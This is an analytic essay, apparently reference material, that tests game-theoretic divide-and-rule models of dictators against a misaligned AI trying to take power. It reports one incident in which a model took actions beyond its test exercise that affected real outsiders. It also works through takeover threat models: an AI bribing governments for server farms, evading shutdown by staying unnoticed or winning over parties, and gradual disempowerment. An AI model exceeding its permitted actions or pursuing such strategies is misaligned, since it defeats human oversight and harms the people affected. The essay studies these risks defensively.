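# Misaligned AI as a challenger for power: which results about divide-and-rule carry over from entrenched rulers

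## What the ruler models say and why a misaligned AI may not fit them

Divide-and-rule means keeping or gaining power by rewarding some opponents so that they do not join the rest. In recent decades, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of it, mainly to describe dictators who govern countries with weak courts and no settled procedure for replacing a leader.

These models explain how a ruler whom almost everyone would like to remove stays in office. His subjects could depose him if they acted together, but bribing one group can be enough to stop them. Imagine a country of farmers and herders. Each group earns 100 a year, and the ruler takes 50 from each. Neither group can depose him alone, but together they can, and afterwards each would keep its 100. Suppose the farmers propose a revolt. Before the herders answer, the ruler offers to take nothing from them this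 year and to give them 40, which he will take from the farmers on top of the usual 50. The herders would end the year with 140 if they refused to revolt, compared with 100 if they joined, and their refusal would leave the farmers with 10. Farmers who foresee this never propose the revolt, so the ruler goes on taking 50 from each group without paying a bribe. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) presents a model built on this mechanism, in which the ruler exploits everyone and nobody challenges him.

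Fear can keep a ruler's supporters loyal, as a bribe can. In *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies*, Padro i Miquel (2006) modelled a country of two ethnic groups whose ruler robs his own group and robs the other group more. His own group could throw him out, but nobody controls the succession, and the next ruler might come from the other group and rob them more, so they keep him. The change they fear happened in Kenya in 1978, when Jomo Kenyatta died and political dominance passed from his group, the Kikuyu, to the Kalenjin, the group of his successor, Daniel arap Moi.

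Both accounts begin with a ruler already in power. The ruler of the farmers and herders can threaten to take 90 from the farmers because he has tax collectors and soldiers, and because everyone expects people to obey them. Padro i Miquel assumes "a huge degree of incumbency advantage", meaning that a leader whose own group backs him may be far more likely to survive than one would expect from the group's size.

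A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system sought power, it would begin without recognised authority, taxes or police, on computers that other people own. Researchers have worried that it could still play human factions against one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman described a similar bargain, in which the AI offers advanced technology to countries that lag behind and asks for robots and server farms in return. Patel doubted that any government would be so stupid. Shulman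 replied that each government would know that another might take the deal, though he granted that there would "obviously" be trouble over trust.

An incumbent already holds power and keeps it unless others remove it. A challenger must still acquire power, like insurgents, coup plotters and the AI in Shulman's scenario. A defender is whoever holds power when a challenger acts, which in the case of an AI means human institutions. In the ruler models, an incumbent divides his subjects. An AI that bargains with governments would instead be a challenger trying to divide the people who control the armies.

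### The ideas the models use

In game theory, a game is a description of who can choose, in what order, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. Two drivers who meet at a one-lane bridge are playing a game. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. For example, everyone driving on the same side of the road is an equilibrium, whether that side is the left or the right. An equilibrium can be bad for the people in it, as the example of the silent farmers shows.

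The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to today's. Someone who values £100 next year the same as £80 now has a discount factor of 0.8, and a lower value means they are more short-sighted. The bribe gives the herders 40 more this year than a successful revolt would, but it keeps the ruler in place, which leaves them 50 worse off in every later year. They do better by taking the bribe if their discount factor is below 4/9, or about 0.44. The ruler could raise his offer, but herders with a discount factor above two thirds would refuse even if he took everything from the farmers and kept nothing himself.

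The ruler would do better if he could offer the herders a permanent share of the farmers' income. But once the revolt has failed he has no reason to go on paying, and the herders know it. A promise is credible if the person making it will still have a reason to keep it when it falls due. A café that is about to close, for example, may not honour its loyalty cards, because it no longer needs its regulars. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) named the ruler's version of this difficulty the autocrat's credibility problem. Padro i Miquel observes that the ruler's rivals face it too, since an opposition leader would like to promise the ruler's supporters that he will not rob them, but they have no reason to believe him.

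Even without bribes, people who share an enemy may fail to act against it, because each wants to act only if enough others do. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats restraining rulers as a coordination problem of this kind. Citizens have to police the limits on their government together, but their differing positions make it hard to agree on how.

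*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) combines most of these ideas in a single model about AI. The divider is a movement of companies and people who favour replacing human work, rather than an AI with aims of its own. The movement's opponents start out in separate groups. They can merge if every member agrees and accepts a one-off loss, and merging changes their chance of winning a series of battles.

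In the simplest case, the opposition faces a single opponent twice as strong as itself. It wins with probability one third if united and 0.24 if split into two halves. If victory would bring each member a yearly benefit worth twice the cost of merging, a member gains from the merger only if their discount factor is at least 0.84. Fairly mild impatience is therefore enough to keep the opposition divided. The rule that everyone must agree adds a coordination problem. If the others refuse, one member's consent changes nothing, so universal refusal is an equilibrium however patient the members are.

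### What changes when the divider has not yet won

One can check whether each of these results applies to a misaligned AI by finding the step that requires existing power, replacing that power with what a challenger would have, and solving the model again. The answer then needs to be compared with what historians and political scientists know about rebels, coups, conquests and revolutionary parties, because a model can be consistent without describing any real actor. There is some support for comparing a misaligned AI with human plotters. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the danger that a small group could use AI to seize a country, maintains that its threat models "largely translate like-for-like" to a takeover by AI. But that is a judgement about broad scenarios, and it does not settle whether a particular theorem still holds.

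Each result in a model gets one of four verdicts, so the verdicts can differ within one model. A result carries over if it still holds when the divider is a challenger. It is weakened if it holds only under narrower conditions or with a smaller effect. It is reversed if something that helped a ruler hurts a challenger, or the other way round. It is inapplicable if it concerns something a challenger does not have.

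The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, has already applied ruler models to AI, and the outcome shows how much the starting point matters. In one of Thompson's settings a misaligned AI is so strong that people can neither punish it nor flee. Each year it can seize everything they have made, or it can take a share and leave them a reason to go on producing. Total seizure yields S the first time and a smaller amount, s, in every later year, because people stop bothering to produce. Taking a share yields T every year. With a discount factor δ, the AI holds back if

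δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, a discount factor of one half is enough. Thompson expects a digital system's discount factor to be well above that, since it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that a dominant AI would behave like a rational autocrat rather than a raider. Its dominance would give it something close to a property right in future human output, so ruining that output would be against its own interest.

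A challenger has no such right. Suppose that defenders have an even chance of shutting the AI down each year, whatever it does. Next year's payoff then counts for half as much as before. An AI as patient as Thompson supposes, with a discount factor of 0.99, chooses as if the factor were 0.495, just under the threshold, and seizes everything it can reach. The AI has more reason for restraint if stealing makes defenders act sooner. In Thompson's opening case, people can still punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, so the AI prefers to trade. However, that restraint depends on the defenders' strength and would end when they lost it. The result about the rational autocrat is therefore weaker for a challenger.

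A second conclusion in the same paper carries over less well. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that care only about the near future, in the hope that such systems will not seek power. Thompson warns that this may backfire, because a short-sighted AI takes what it can when a patient one would hold back. The inequality supports this warning for an AI that already dominates. But an AI that still has to win power faces losses and dangers early in the attempt and rewards only later, so short-sightedness gives it a reason not to try. This reverses the warning, at least for bids that take a long time to succeed, though a quick theft would still tempt a short-sighted system.

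Park and Tegmark's finding about impatience does carry over to a misaligned AI. The opponent affects a member's decision only through the chances of winning, so wherever unity improves those chances, short-sighted members will be slow to make sacrifices for it, whoever the opponent is. Their advice that complete unity is the best defence is less certain to carry over, because they prove it only for an opponent that is strong enough. They defend that assumption by pointing to the resources behind the AI industry and the steady improvement of its products. If the single opponent is one fifth as strong as the defenders instead of twice as strong, the same formula gives a united movement a 0.83 chance of winning and a movement split into two halves a 0.90 chance, because a united movement loses everything if it loses one battle. This result is partly an artefact of a model in which every part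 gets to make its own stand, and it would be rash to recommend disunity because of it. But a challenger may well start out weak, and the case for unity then needs another argument.

In Padro i Miquel's model of the politics of fear, people put up with a bad ruler because they fear whoever might replace him. A misaligned AI would be the feared replacement, and people would have as little reason to believe its assurances as those of any opposition leader, so their fear would protect human institutions, including bad ones. This holds only while people fear the AI more than they fear one another, which might not be true of the governments in Gloor's and Shulman's scenarios. A state that expects a rival to crush it could prefer the AI's offer. The parts of the model that explain biased taxation don't apply to the AI, because it collects no taxes.

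Applying the ruler results unchanged could therefore lead someone to overstate or understate the danger. They might overstate how easily an AI could split human opposition, because a ruler can bribe the herders with the farmers' taxes, while an AI without tax collectors would have to pay out of its own resources or ask for trust. They might understate the danger because subjects know who rules them, whereas defenders might not know that a challenger existed or which offers came from it. An AI without a treasury could also still have something to sell. Shulman supposes that the technology embodied in such an AI could be worth about as much as the planet, and adds that the more an AI can strengthen its allies, the fewer of them it needs.

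This difference affects what defenders should prepare for. If an AI could buy off a government or a faction as cheaply as a dictator buys off the herders, agreements among rivals to refuse such offers deserve a lot of effort and must be in place before the first offer. If hardly anyone would believe the AI's promises, the larger danger is routes to power that need no human consent, such as breaking into the computers that are supposed to control it.

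## Find where a model relies on the ruler already holding power

A dictator can buy off the herders cheaply because his office gives him several powers. The story of the farmers and the herders leaves most of these powers implicit, but Acemoglu and colleagues state them as assumptions in the full model. A reader can therefore go through the model move by move and find where the ruler uses each one.

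### The model, move by move

In the model, two groups of equal size produce different goods. People choose how much to work, and they work less when taxes are higher. The ruler can set a different tax rate for each group and make a separate payment to each. Acemoglu and colleagues describe such tools in Ghana, where the government taxed cocoa growers heavily, subsidised their seed and fertiliser, and could reserve the subsidies for growers who stayed loyal.

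The ruler has two other sources of income. Natural resources yield a fixed amount, Z, in every period, which goes to whoever governs. Foreign donors send a further amount, F, which stops if the ruler falls. If the groups remove him, they govern together forever, charge no taxes and split Z equally.

Each period under the ruler runs as follows:

1. The ruler announces a tax rate and a payment for each group.
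2. Either group may propose to remove him. If neither does, he stays and his announced terms take effect.
3. If one group proposes removal, the ruler makes a new offer to both groups. He cannot promise more than he can raise in that period.
4. The other group answers. If it agrees to the removal, democracy begins. If it refuses, the ruler stays and his new offer takes effect.

The pivotal group is the group that answers in step 4, and its choice decides who holds power. The last offer is the ruler's right in step 3 to make a new bid after seeing the other side's.

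His best offer to the pivotal group is to charge it no tax, to tax the rebels at whatever rate raises the most money, and to hand over all the proceeds together with Z and F. He survives if the pivotal group prefers one period of this, followed by ordinary life under him, to democracy from now on. Since either group might be the one that answers, his offer has to be good enough for both. With δ for the groups' discount factor, the condition is

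(best offer today) + δ/(1 − δ) × (an ordinary period under the ruler) ≥ 1/(1 − δ) × (a period of democracy).

The fraction δ/(1 − δ) is the total weight of all later periods, each of which counts for less than the one before. On the right-hand side, 1/(1 − δ) also includes today.

### A case with numbers

Suppose that an hour's work produces one unit of output in every group and that there are no natural resources, so Z is 0. Suppose also that the elasticity of labour supply is 1, so people work 1% less when their take-home pay per hour falls by 1%. Each group then supplies 1 − τ units of work at a tax rate of τ. The ruler collects τ(1 − τ) from each group, and the group's welfare, after subtracting the burden of working, is (1 − τ)²/2.

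Under democracy each group gets 1/2 a period. The ruler raises most by setting the tax rate at one half. This brings him 1/4 from each group and leaves each with 1/8. If one group rebels, he can offer the other its untaxed 1/2, the 1/4 that he takes from the rebels, and any foreign aid. The condition becomes

3/4 + F + δ/(1 − δ) × 1/8 ≥ 1/(1 − δ) × 1/2.

Without foreign aid, a group that takes the bribe gains 1/4 today compared with democracy and loses 3/8 in every later period. It accepts only if its discount factor is at most 0.4, so the ruler can tax without restraint only up to that value. At a discount factor of 0.6, he needs aid of at least 0.3125 a period, which is more than he collects from either group.

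A ruler who lacks that money stays in power by lowering his ordinary taxes until the bribe would work again. With a discount factor of 0.6 and no aid, he cuts the rate from 50% to about 18%. Each group's welfare rises from 1/8 to 1/3, and his income drops from 0.5 to 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rate is about 3%. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a constrained kleptocratic regime and show that the ruler always survives in some form. The proof might fail if F were negative, meaning that donors gave more to a democracy than to him.

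These figures come from the general condition. The paper also gives a shorter formula for equal groups, but it omits a term that equals δ/8 in this case, so it puts the limit at 0.5 instead of 0.4. The error appears in Acemoglu and colleagues' 2003 working paper, the journal article, and Acemoglu's 2022 lecture slides, *Political Agency Gone Wrong*.

### Why nobody collects the bribe

Like the farmers, each group foresees that the ruler would outbid it, so neither proposes a revolt and he never reaches step 3. The bribe deters revolt as long as everyone believes he could pay it.

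A group already paying the 50% rate would lose nothing by proposing a revolt, because the ruler cannot raise more from it as a punishment. If it were about to propose one, he could deter it by adding a tiny payment to its announced terms, which it would forfeit by rebelling. Punishment matters more where he has had to keep the tax rate below 50%. With a discount factor of 0.6 and no aid, the rebels' tax rate would jump from 18% to 50%, and their welfare would fall from 1/3 to 1/8.

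The condition does not depend on the ruler's own patience. He gets nothing after losing office, so he would hand over a whole period's revenue to keep it, however little he cared about the future.

Real dictators did pay bribes and punish people. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled the Congo, which he renamed Zaire, from 1965 to 1997. In his first decade, 29 of the country's 212 leading officials went straight from their posts to prison. Nguza Karl-i-Bond became his foreign minister and received a death sentence for treason in 1977, but was prime minister by 1979, an exile by 1981, and ambassador to the United States by 1985. In the model, everyone foresees everyone else's choices, so the ruler never has to pay a bribe or punish anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that adding uncertainty would produce occasional punishments. Mobutu's career is good evidence that rulers reward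 and punish selectively, but weaker evidence that a bribe can deter challenges without being paid.

### What helps and harms the ruler

Besides the deterrent effect of the unpaid bribe, the model has five results that one can test on a challenger.

Outside money helps the ruler by enlarging his offer without making democracy more attractive, because the donors stop paying when he falls. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Western aid during the Cold War may have strengthened kleptocrats in this way.

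Short-sighted opponents help him as well, as the limit of 0.4 on the discount factor shows.

Low productivity usually helps the ruler. Higher productivity would let him collect more tax from the rebel group to fund the bribe, but it would also give the pivotal group more to gain from freedom. With an elasticity of 1, the second effect is larger whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.4. For example, at a discount factor of 0.6, halving what an hour's work produces would reduce the aid he needs from 0.3125 to about 0.08.

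Resource rents, Z, help the ruler if the groups' discount factor is below one half and harm him if it is above, because he can offer the pivotal group all of Z today, whereas democracy would give it half of Z in every period. At a discount factor of 0.45, a Z of 0.625 lets him tax without restraint and without aid. At 0.6, a Z of 1 raises the aid he needs from 0.3125 to 0.5625. Acemoglu and colleagues think the lower range is more realistic, based on what they call "casual empiricism", since kleptocrats have often governed resource-rich countries such as Nigeria and Sierra Leone. They add that a period in the model need not be a year, so a discount factor below one half is less extreme than it sounds.

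Inequality between the groups harms the ruler. If one group's productivity is 1.2 and the other's is 0.8, the stronger group has more to gain from democracy and the weaker one yields less tax with which to bribe it. The highest discount factor at which he can tax both without restraint falls from 0.4 to about 0.23. Acemoglu and colleagues point to Botswana's cattle owners and Mauritius's sugar planters as producers strong enough to hold a government in check. (The Acemoglu and colleagues abstract has this result the wrong way round.)

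The result about inequality depends on the order of moves. If the ruler could wait until both groups had agreed to remove him before making an offer, he would buy off the weaker group, which is cheaper, with the stronger group's taxes. The same inequality would then raise the limit from 0.4 to 0.6. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and consider their own order more plausible. That may be so for a ruler, but anyone applying the result to another kind of divider would need to check which order fits.

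The historical support for these results is uneven. Mobutu fits them well, since he had copper and foreign aid and ruled a poor, fragmented country. Rafael Trujillo, who ran the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, had little aid and no great mineral wealth, so his case matches the model only in the country's poverty and its lack of an established elite.

### What the ruler owes to his office

The ruler has five advantages only because he already governs. Removing them one at a time, while keeping the numbers from the worked case, shows how much he depends on each.

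The model's default outcome, if nobody acts, is that the ruler stays in power, so he survives as long as one group refuses to help remove him. If either group could remove him alone, he would have to satisfy both at once. Without aid or resources, he could not tax anyone and still leave both groups as well off as they would be under democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a ruler who needed every group's support would face the kind of political institutions that these countries lack.

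Being able to make the last offer lets the ruler exploit both groups at the same time. If his first announcement were final, he could still survive by leaving one group untaxed in every period, since that group would gain nothing from a revolt, but he would collect 1/4 a period instead of 1/2. A ruler who has the last offer can also benefit from permanently favouring one group, though Acemoglu and colleagues do not consider this. In the worked case without aid, it earns him more than cutting both groups' taxes once the discount factor is above about 0.65.

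The ruler pays for the bribe by taxing the group that rebels. If he could not tax that group and had no outside money, he could offer the pivotal group only its own untaxed income, which it would also keep under democracy. No group that cared at all about the future would then accept the 50% tax rate. At a discount factor of 0.6, the aid he needs to impose that rate rises from 0.3125 to 0.5625 if he cannot tax the rebels.

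The ruler owns the rents, which gives him money that nobody has to earn. If the two groups owned the mines in equal shares and he could not touch the proceeds, the rent term Z would drop out of the condition. Foreign aid depends even more directly on his holding office, since donors send it only while he rules.

The bribe works because the ruler stays in power and can deal with the pivotal group again. He would give up a period's income because he expects to collect taxes in every later period. The group's decision to accept depends on how it expects him to treat it later. With a discount factor of 0.6 and no aid, it accepts only because it expects the tax rate to return to 18%. If it expected 50%, it would choose democracy.

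These five items can serve as a checklist for other models. Three features of the model favour the groups and need a separate check: each group acts as one body, a revolt uses no resources, and no new dictator follows the old one. There is also a gap in the history, because Mobutu and Trujillo were army and police commanders who took power through coups, before they had a treasury they could use to divide anyone.

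### Two models in which nobody holds office

Park and Tegmark model a conflict without a ruler. The movement that promotes AI and the people who resist it fight over a row of battlefields until one side has lost everything. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The odds in a battle are the ratio of the strengths of the two parts that meet.

These rules explain why a split hurts the resisters when their opponent is united and twice as strong. If the resisters unite, they fight one battle at odds of one to two. If they split into two halves, each half fights at odds of one to four and so has a one-in-five chance of winning a battle. The second half can still fight if the first loses, but this only partly makes up for the worse odds, and the resisters' overall chance of winning falls from 0.33 to 0.24.

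Another parameter gives attackers or defenders an advantage by changing the odds of battles on home ground. In this example it affects only the second stand. A defender's advantage would have to multiply the odds there by four to bring the divided side's chance back to 0.33, while an attacker's advantage of the same size would lower it to 0.21. This parameter is the closest the model comes to incumbency, but it gives neither side a treasury or a right to make offers.

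Some members refuse to unite because of what they believe about the opponent. Someone who thinks the opponent is twenty times as strong expects unity to raise the chance of winning from 2.5% to 4.8%, and may decide this is not worth the sacrifice. Someone who hopes to gain from the opponent's victory will refuse even if uniting requires no sacrifice. A challenger could benefit from either belief without holding office.

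Park and Tegmark's historical examples include a British attack in North Africa during the Second World War, in which 36,000 troops defeated 150,000 Italians and took 130,000 prisoners. The example suggests that a weaker attacker can benefit when its enemy is spread out, but the simplest version of their model doesn't explain the result. If troop numbers measured strength, the Italians would have had an 81% chance of winning when united and an 87% chance when split in two. Park and Tegmark attribute the defeat to British mobility and to Italian positions too far apart to support one another, and the simplest version of the model includes neither factor.

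*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) studies an attacker who divides two victims without bribing either. The attacker may want to conquer only the first victim or both, and the victims do not know which. They do better by fighting together than by surrendering, but worse by fighting alone. The second victim would therefore join the first's defence if it knew that it was next. It stays out when the danger to itself seems small enough, and the first victim, expecting no help, surrenders.

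Division can become easier when an attacker must give up more to attack. In the paper's numerical example, the bystander joins the resistance if it thinks the chance of being next is above 60%. When the attacker must give up between 20% and 25% of the most that a target could be worth, the victims would unite, so nobody attacks. Just above 25%, the bystander can reason that only an attacker with a special grievance would give up so much, and stay out. If the victims settle on that reading, the probability of an attack jumps from zero to about 94%. They could also still settle on joint resistance, so division is possible but not certain.

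The checklist gives these answers for the two models:

| Advantage of office | Park and Tegmark | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | None, since the battles continue until one side has lost everything | The victims keep what they have |
| Last offer | Nobody makes offers | Nobody makes offers, and the bystander decides after seeing whether the first victim fights |
| Power to tax rebels | None | None |
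| Ownership of rents | None, since each side starts with a fixed strength | None |
| Staying in place to deal again | Only the winner remains | The attacker can turn on the bystander after the first victim surrenders |

Neither model requires the divider to govern the people it divides, so a challenger's lack of office is no reason to reject the results. But both require the divider to have some strength of its own. In the model of Che and colleagues, the attacker must be so dangerous that a lone victim would rather surrender than fight, and their main examples, Germany in 1938 and Russia in 2014, were states with armies. A misaligned AI that one company or government could defeat alone would not meet that condition. If the AI were stronger, its first hostile act would put other institutions in the bystander's position, where they would have to judge whether they were seeing one developer's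 fault or the start of something aimed at them too.

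## Ask what happens if nobody acts

A dictator usually stays in office if nobody acts, because his opponents have to organise to remove him. A rebel leader loses if his followers stay at home. The default outcome is therefore a better guide to what someone using divide-and-rule has to do than whether they are called a ruler or a challenger.

### How many parties each side needs

Suppose ten parties, such as provinces or army commanders, share power in a country, and removing the ruler takes eight of them. He survives if three refuse, because only seven are left. A challenger who needs eight of the ten to act for him before he can take office must win over eight. The ruler needs fewer because he stays in power if nobody acts.

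If k of n parties must agree to change the default, someone who wants the change needs k of them, and someone who wants to prevent it needs n − k + 1. The two numbers are about equal when change takes a bare majority. Defending the default is easier than changing it when change takes more than a bare majority, and harder when it takes less.

A challenger who needs eight parties to accept is far less likely to succeed than a ruler who needs three. Suppose that each of the ten parties has a 30% chance of accepting an offer and decides independently of the others. The ruler then has a 62% chance of getting at least three acceptances, while a challenger whose offers are just as attractive has about one chance in 630 of getting at least eight. To match the ruler's 62%, the challenger would need offers that each party had a 78% chance of accepting.

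These figures depend on the parties deciding separately. If all ten relied on the same information and always accepted or refused together, the ruler and the challenger would each have a 30% chance. Anything that leads the parties to make the same choice, such as a public sign that the challenger is winning, therefore helps the challenger and, in this example, hurts the ruler.

Parties that pay no attention count in favour of the default outcome. If four of the ten never hear of the plot, the challenger cannot reach eight however much he offers, so the ruler is safe without offering anything.

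Defending the default can also be the harder task. Suppose an AI system runs by default, but any one of ten parties can switch it off alone. To block a shutdown, the AI must win over all ten. If it has an independent 30% chance of persuading each party, its chance of persuading them all is about one in 170,000. But a party that notices nothing wrong will leave the switch alone, so the AI could also survive by going unnoticed. Ten switches give little protection if all ten parties rely on the same faulty monitoring.

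What each switch controls also matters. If ten companies run separate copies of a system and each can stop only its own, all ten must act to shut down every copy, and the AI needs only one company to leave its copy running.

| If nobody acts | What would change that | Parties the AI must win over |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gets no control | Eight of ten agree to hand it over | 8 |
| The system keeps running | Eight of ten agree to stop it | 3 |
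| The system keeps running | Any one of ten stops it | 10 |
| Ten separate copies keep running | All ten companies stop their own copy | 1, to keep one copy running |
| The system stops when its permit expires | Eight of ten renew the permit | 8 |

With the permit in the last row, inattention helps the defenders, because a system that has to win eight renewals cannot survive by going unnoticed.

### In use by default, but without control

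A misaligned AI would hold no office, but people might already have installed it in many places and might leave it running unless they agreed to stop it. It would then be an incumbent in the sense that it keeps running by default, but it would still be a challenger for control of budgets, weapons or its own computers.

Products on sale in late 2026 already have this mixture of defaults. OpenAI offers personal agents called Dots, AI systems that carry out tasks through a user's own accounts. It launched them in September for ChatGPT Pro subscribers and extended them in December to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. They are "enabled by default" on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so an organisation on that plan has to act if it does not want them.

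A Dot keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, and reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can also sign in to websites through a password manager, but that users in the United States who let them shop have to approve each purchase. If the user does nothing, the Dot keeps watching the bill and buys nothing. The approval step keeps the agent in a challenger's position on spending, at least as long as people read what they approve.

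OpenAI could presumably withdraw all Dots on its own. But each user who comes to rely on a Dot has a reason to object, and OpenAI would lose income. The same pressure exists inside AI companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards this as ordinary business. Anthropic can still stop using Claude at any time, but it would have to find someone else to do that work.

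### Losing power without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could lose power through this kind of reliance, without any AI seizing it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran the security forces, governments would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

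Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on human oversight loses business to faster rivals, and a state that does so falls behind other states. Each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the worse one, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

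The counting rule helps explain why this would be hard to reverse. A firm can replace its own staff without asking anyone, but an agreement to stop might need every competitor to join, because a firm that holds back alone loses customers. If ten firms all had to keep to the agreement, one defector could break it. The market would already be rewarding defection, so nobody would need to bribe a firm to divide the group.

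People might notice and organise, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing profits to influence politics and public opinion, so resistance to new laws would increase as automation advanced. The early stages could also look like prosperity, with the economy growing quickly. These are good reasons to expect people to act late, but they do not show that late action would fail. Kulveit and colleagues list where any tipping point lies as an open research question.

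Another possible safeguard is that governments, markets and culture keep one another in check. But influence between them can work against the public, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and attitudes. A remedy in one area can also weaken another. If a government supports citizens who no longer earn wages, they come to depend on it just as it stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can take less notice of their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes, although people still staff Norway's.

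Past technology made most people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI could compete in almost all mental work. This is a forecast, and we can't confirm it or rule it out from the history of earlier machines. The argument is much weaker if people keep an advantage in enough kinds of work.

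If workers lost their influence, the owners of AI companies might lose theirs too. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. This example shows that property may not protect its owners' power, but because the entrepreneurs were human, it doesn't show that power could pass to machines.

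Kulveit and colleagues consider requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind. They conclude that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

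Gradual disempowerment does not require a misaligned AI, but a misaligned AI would benefit from it. At first, the company that owns a system can switch it off without anyone else's consent. Suppose that hospitals, power grids and ministries came to depend on the system, so that a shutdown needed the consent of eight parties out of ten. Three refusals would then be enough to keep it running. Results about rulers who keep power when their opponents fail to act would carry over to whether the system keeps running, but not to whether it gains powers that people would still have to grant it.

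### What the current systems could do

How urgent this is depends on how much harm present systems could do if they were misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic considers such harm more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. If that is right, personal agents are a smaller worry than the systems that help build the next generation of AI, and the closest human comparison may be an insider's coup.

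METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, broadly agreed with the rating. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing from the review.

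A judgment that risk is low because models have limited capabilities becomes less reassuring as those capabilities grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, this time looking at risk from the automation of AI research. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that AI was speeding up research there by a factor of 1.97.

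Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

Limited capabilities have not prevented smaller harms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, as was its standard practice, and ran the test without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The model was working on an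 assigned task, so these runs are weak evidence of power-seeking. But it reached outsiders without having to persuade anyone, because the connection was already open. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default, which it could do without anyone else's cooperation.

### Applying the test

Applying the test to a threat model means naming the decision, asking what happens if nobody makes it, and counting how many parties must agree to change that outcome. A plan to take power usually involves several decisions, and each needs its own count.

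In Shulman's scenario, an AI offers governments advanced technology in exchange for server farms. The first decision is whether to give it the server farms. If nobody acts, it gets none, so the AI is a challenger. But it needs only one government to accept. If ten governments each had an independent 5% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 40%.

The other nine governments next decide whether to let the server farms operate. The AI is now the incumbent, since the machines run unless someone stops them. The AI needs only one government to hold back if stopping the machines takes all nine, but it needs all nine to hold back if any one of them could destroy the server farms alone.

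## Solve the model again with the AI as challenger

Even if an AI needs only one government to accept its offer, the offer has to be worth accepting. The two-group model can give an idea of how large the offer must be, if the model starts with a democracy that the AI wants to overthrow instead of a dictator whom the groups want to remove. This version is this reference's own, not Acemoglu and colleagues', and its numbers are examples that are not based on data. They are useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect and whether it is the same as it was for the ruler.

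### What a helper would charge

The two groups work and earn as they did in the worked case, so each has a welfare of 1/2 a period under democracy and 1/8 under a 50% tax. The AI has funds of its own and needs the help of one group. An attempt to take power goes like this:

1. The AI offers one group a payment, W, in return for its help.
2. If the group refuses, democracy continues.
3. If the group accepts, it keeps W whatever happens next. The attempt succeeds with probability p.
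4. If the attempt fails, democracy continues and the helper pays a penalty, c.
5. If the attempt succeeds, the AI rules from the next period onwards and taxes both groups at 50%.

The helper gets no tax exemption in step 5, because the AI no longer needs the helper once it has won. An AI might promise an exemption anyway, but the model assumes nobody would believe it.

A helper therefore gives up 3/8 in every period after a successful attempt. With δ again for the groups' discount factor, the total loss is

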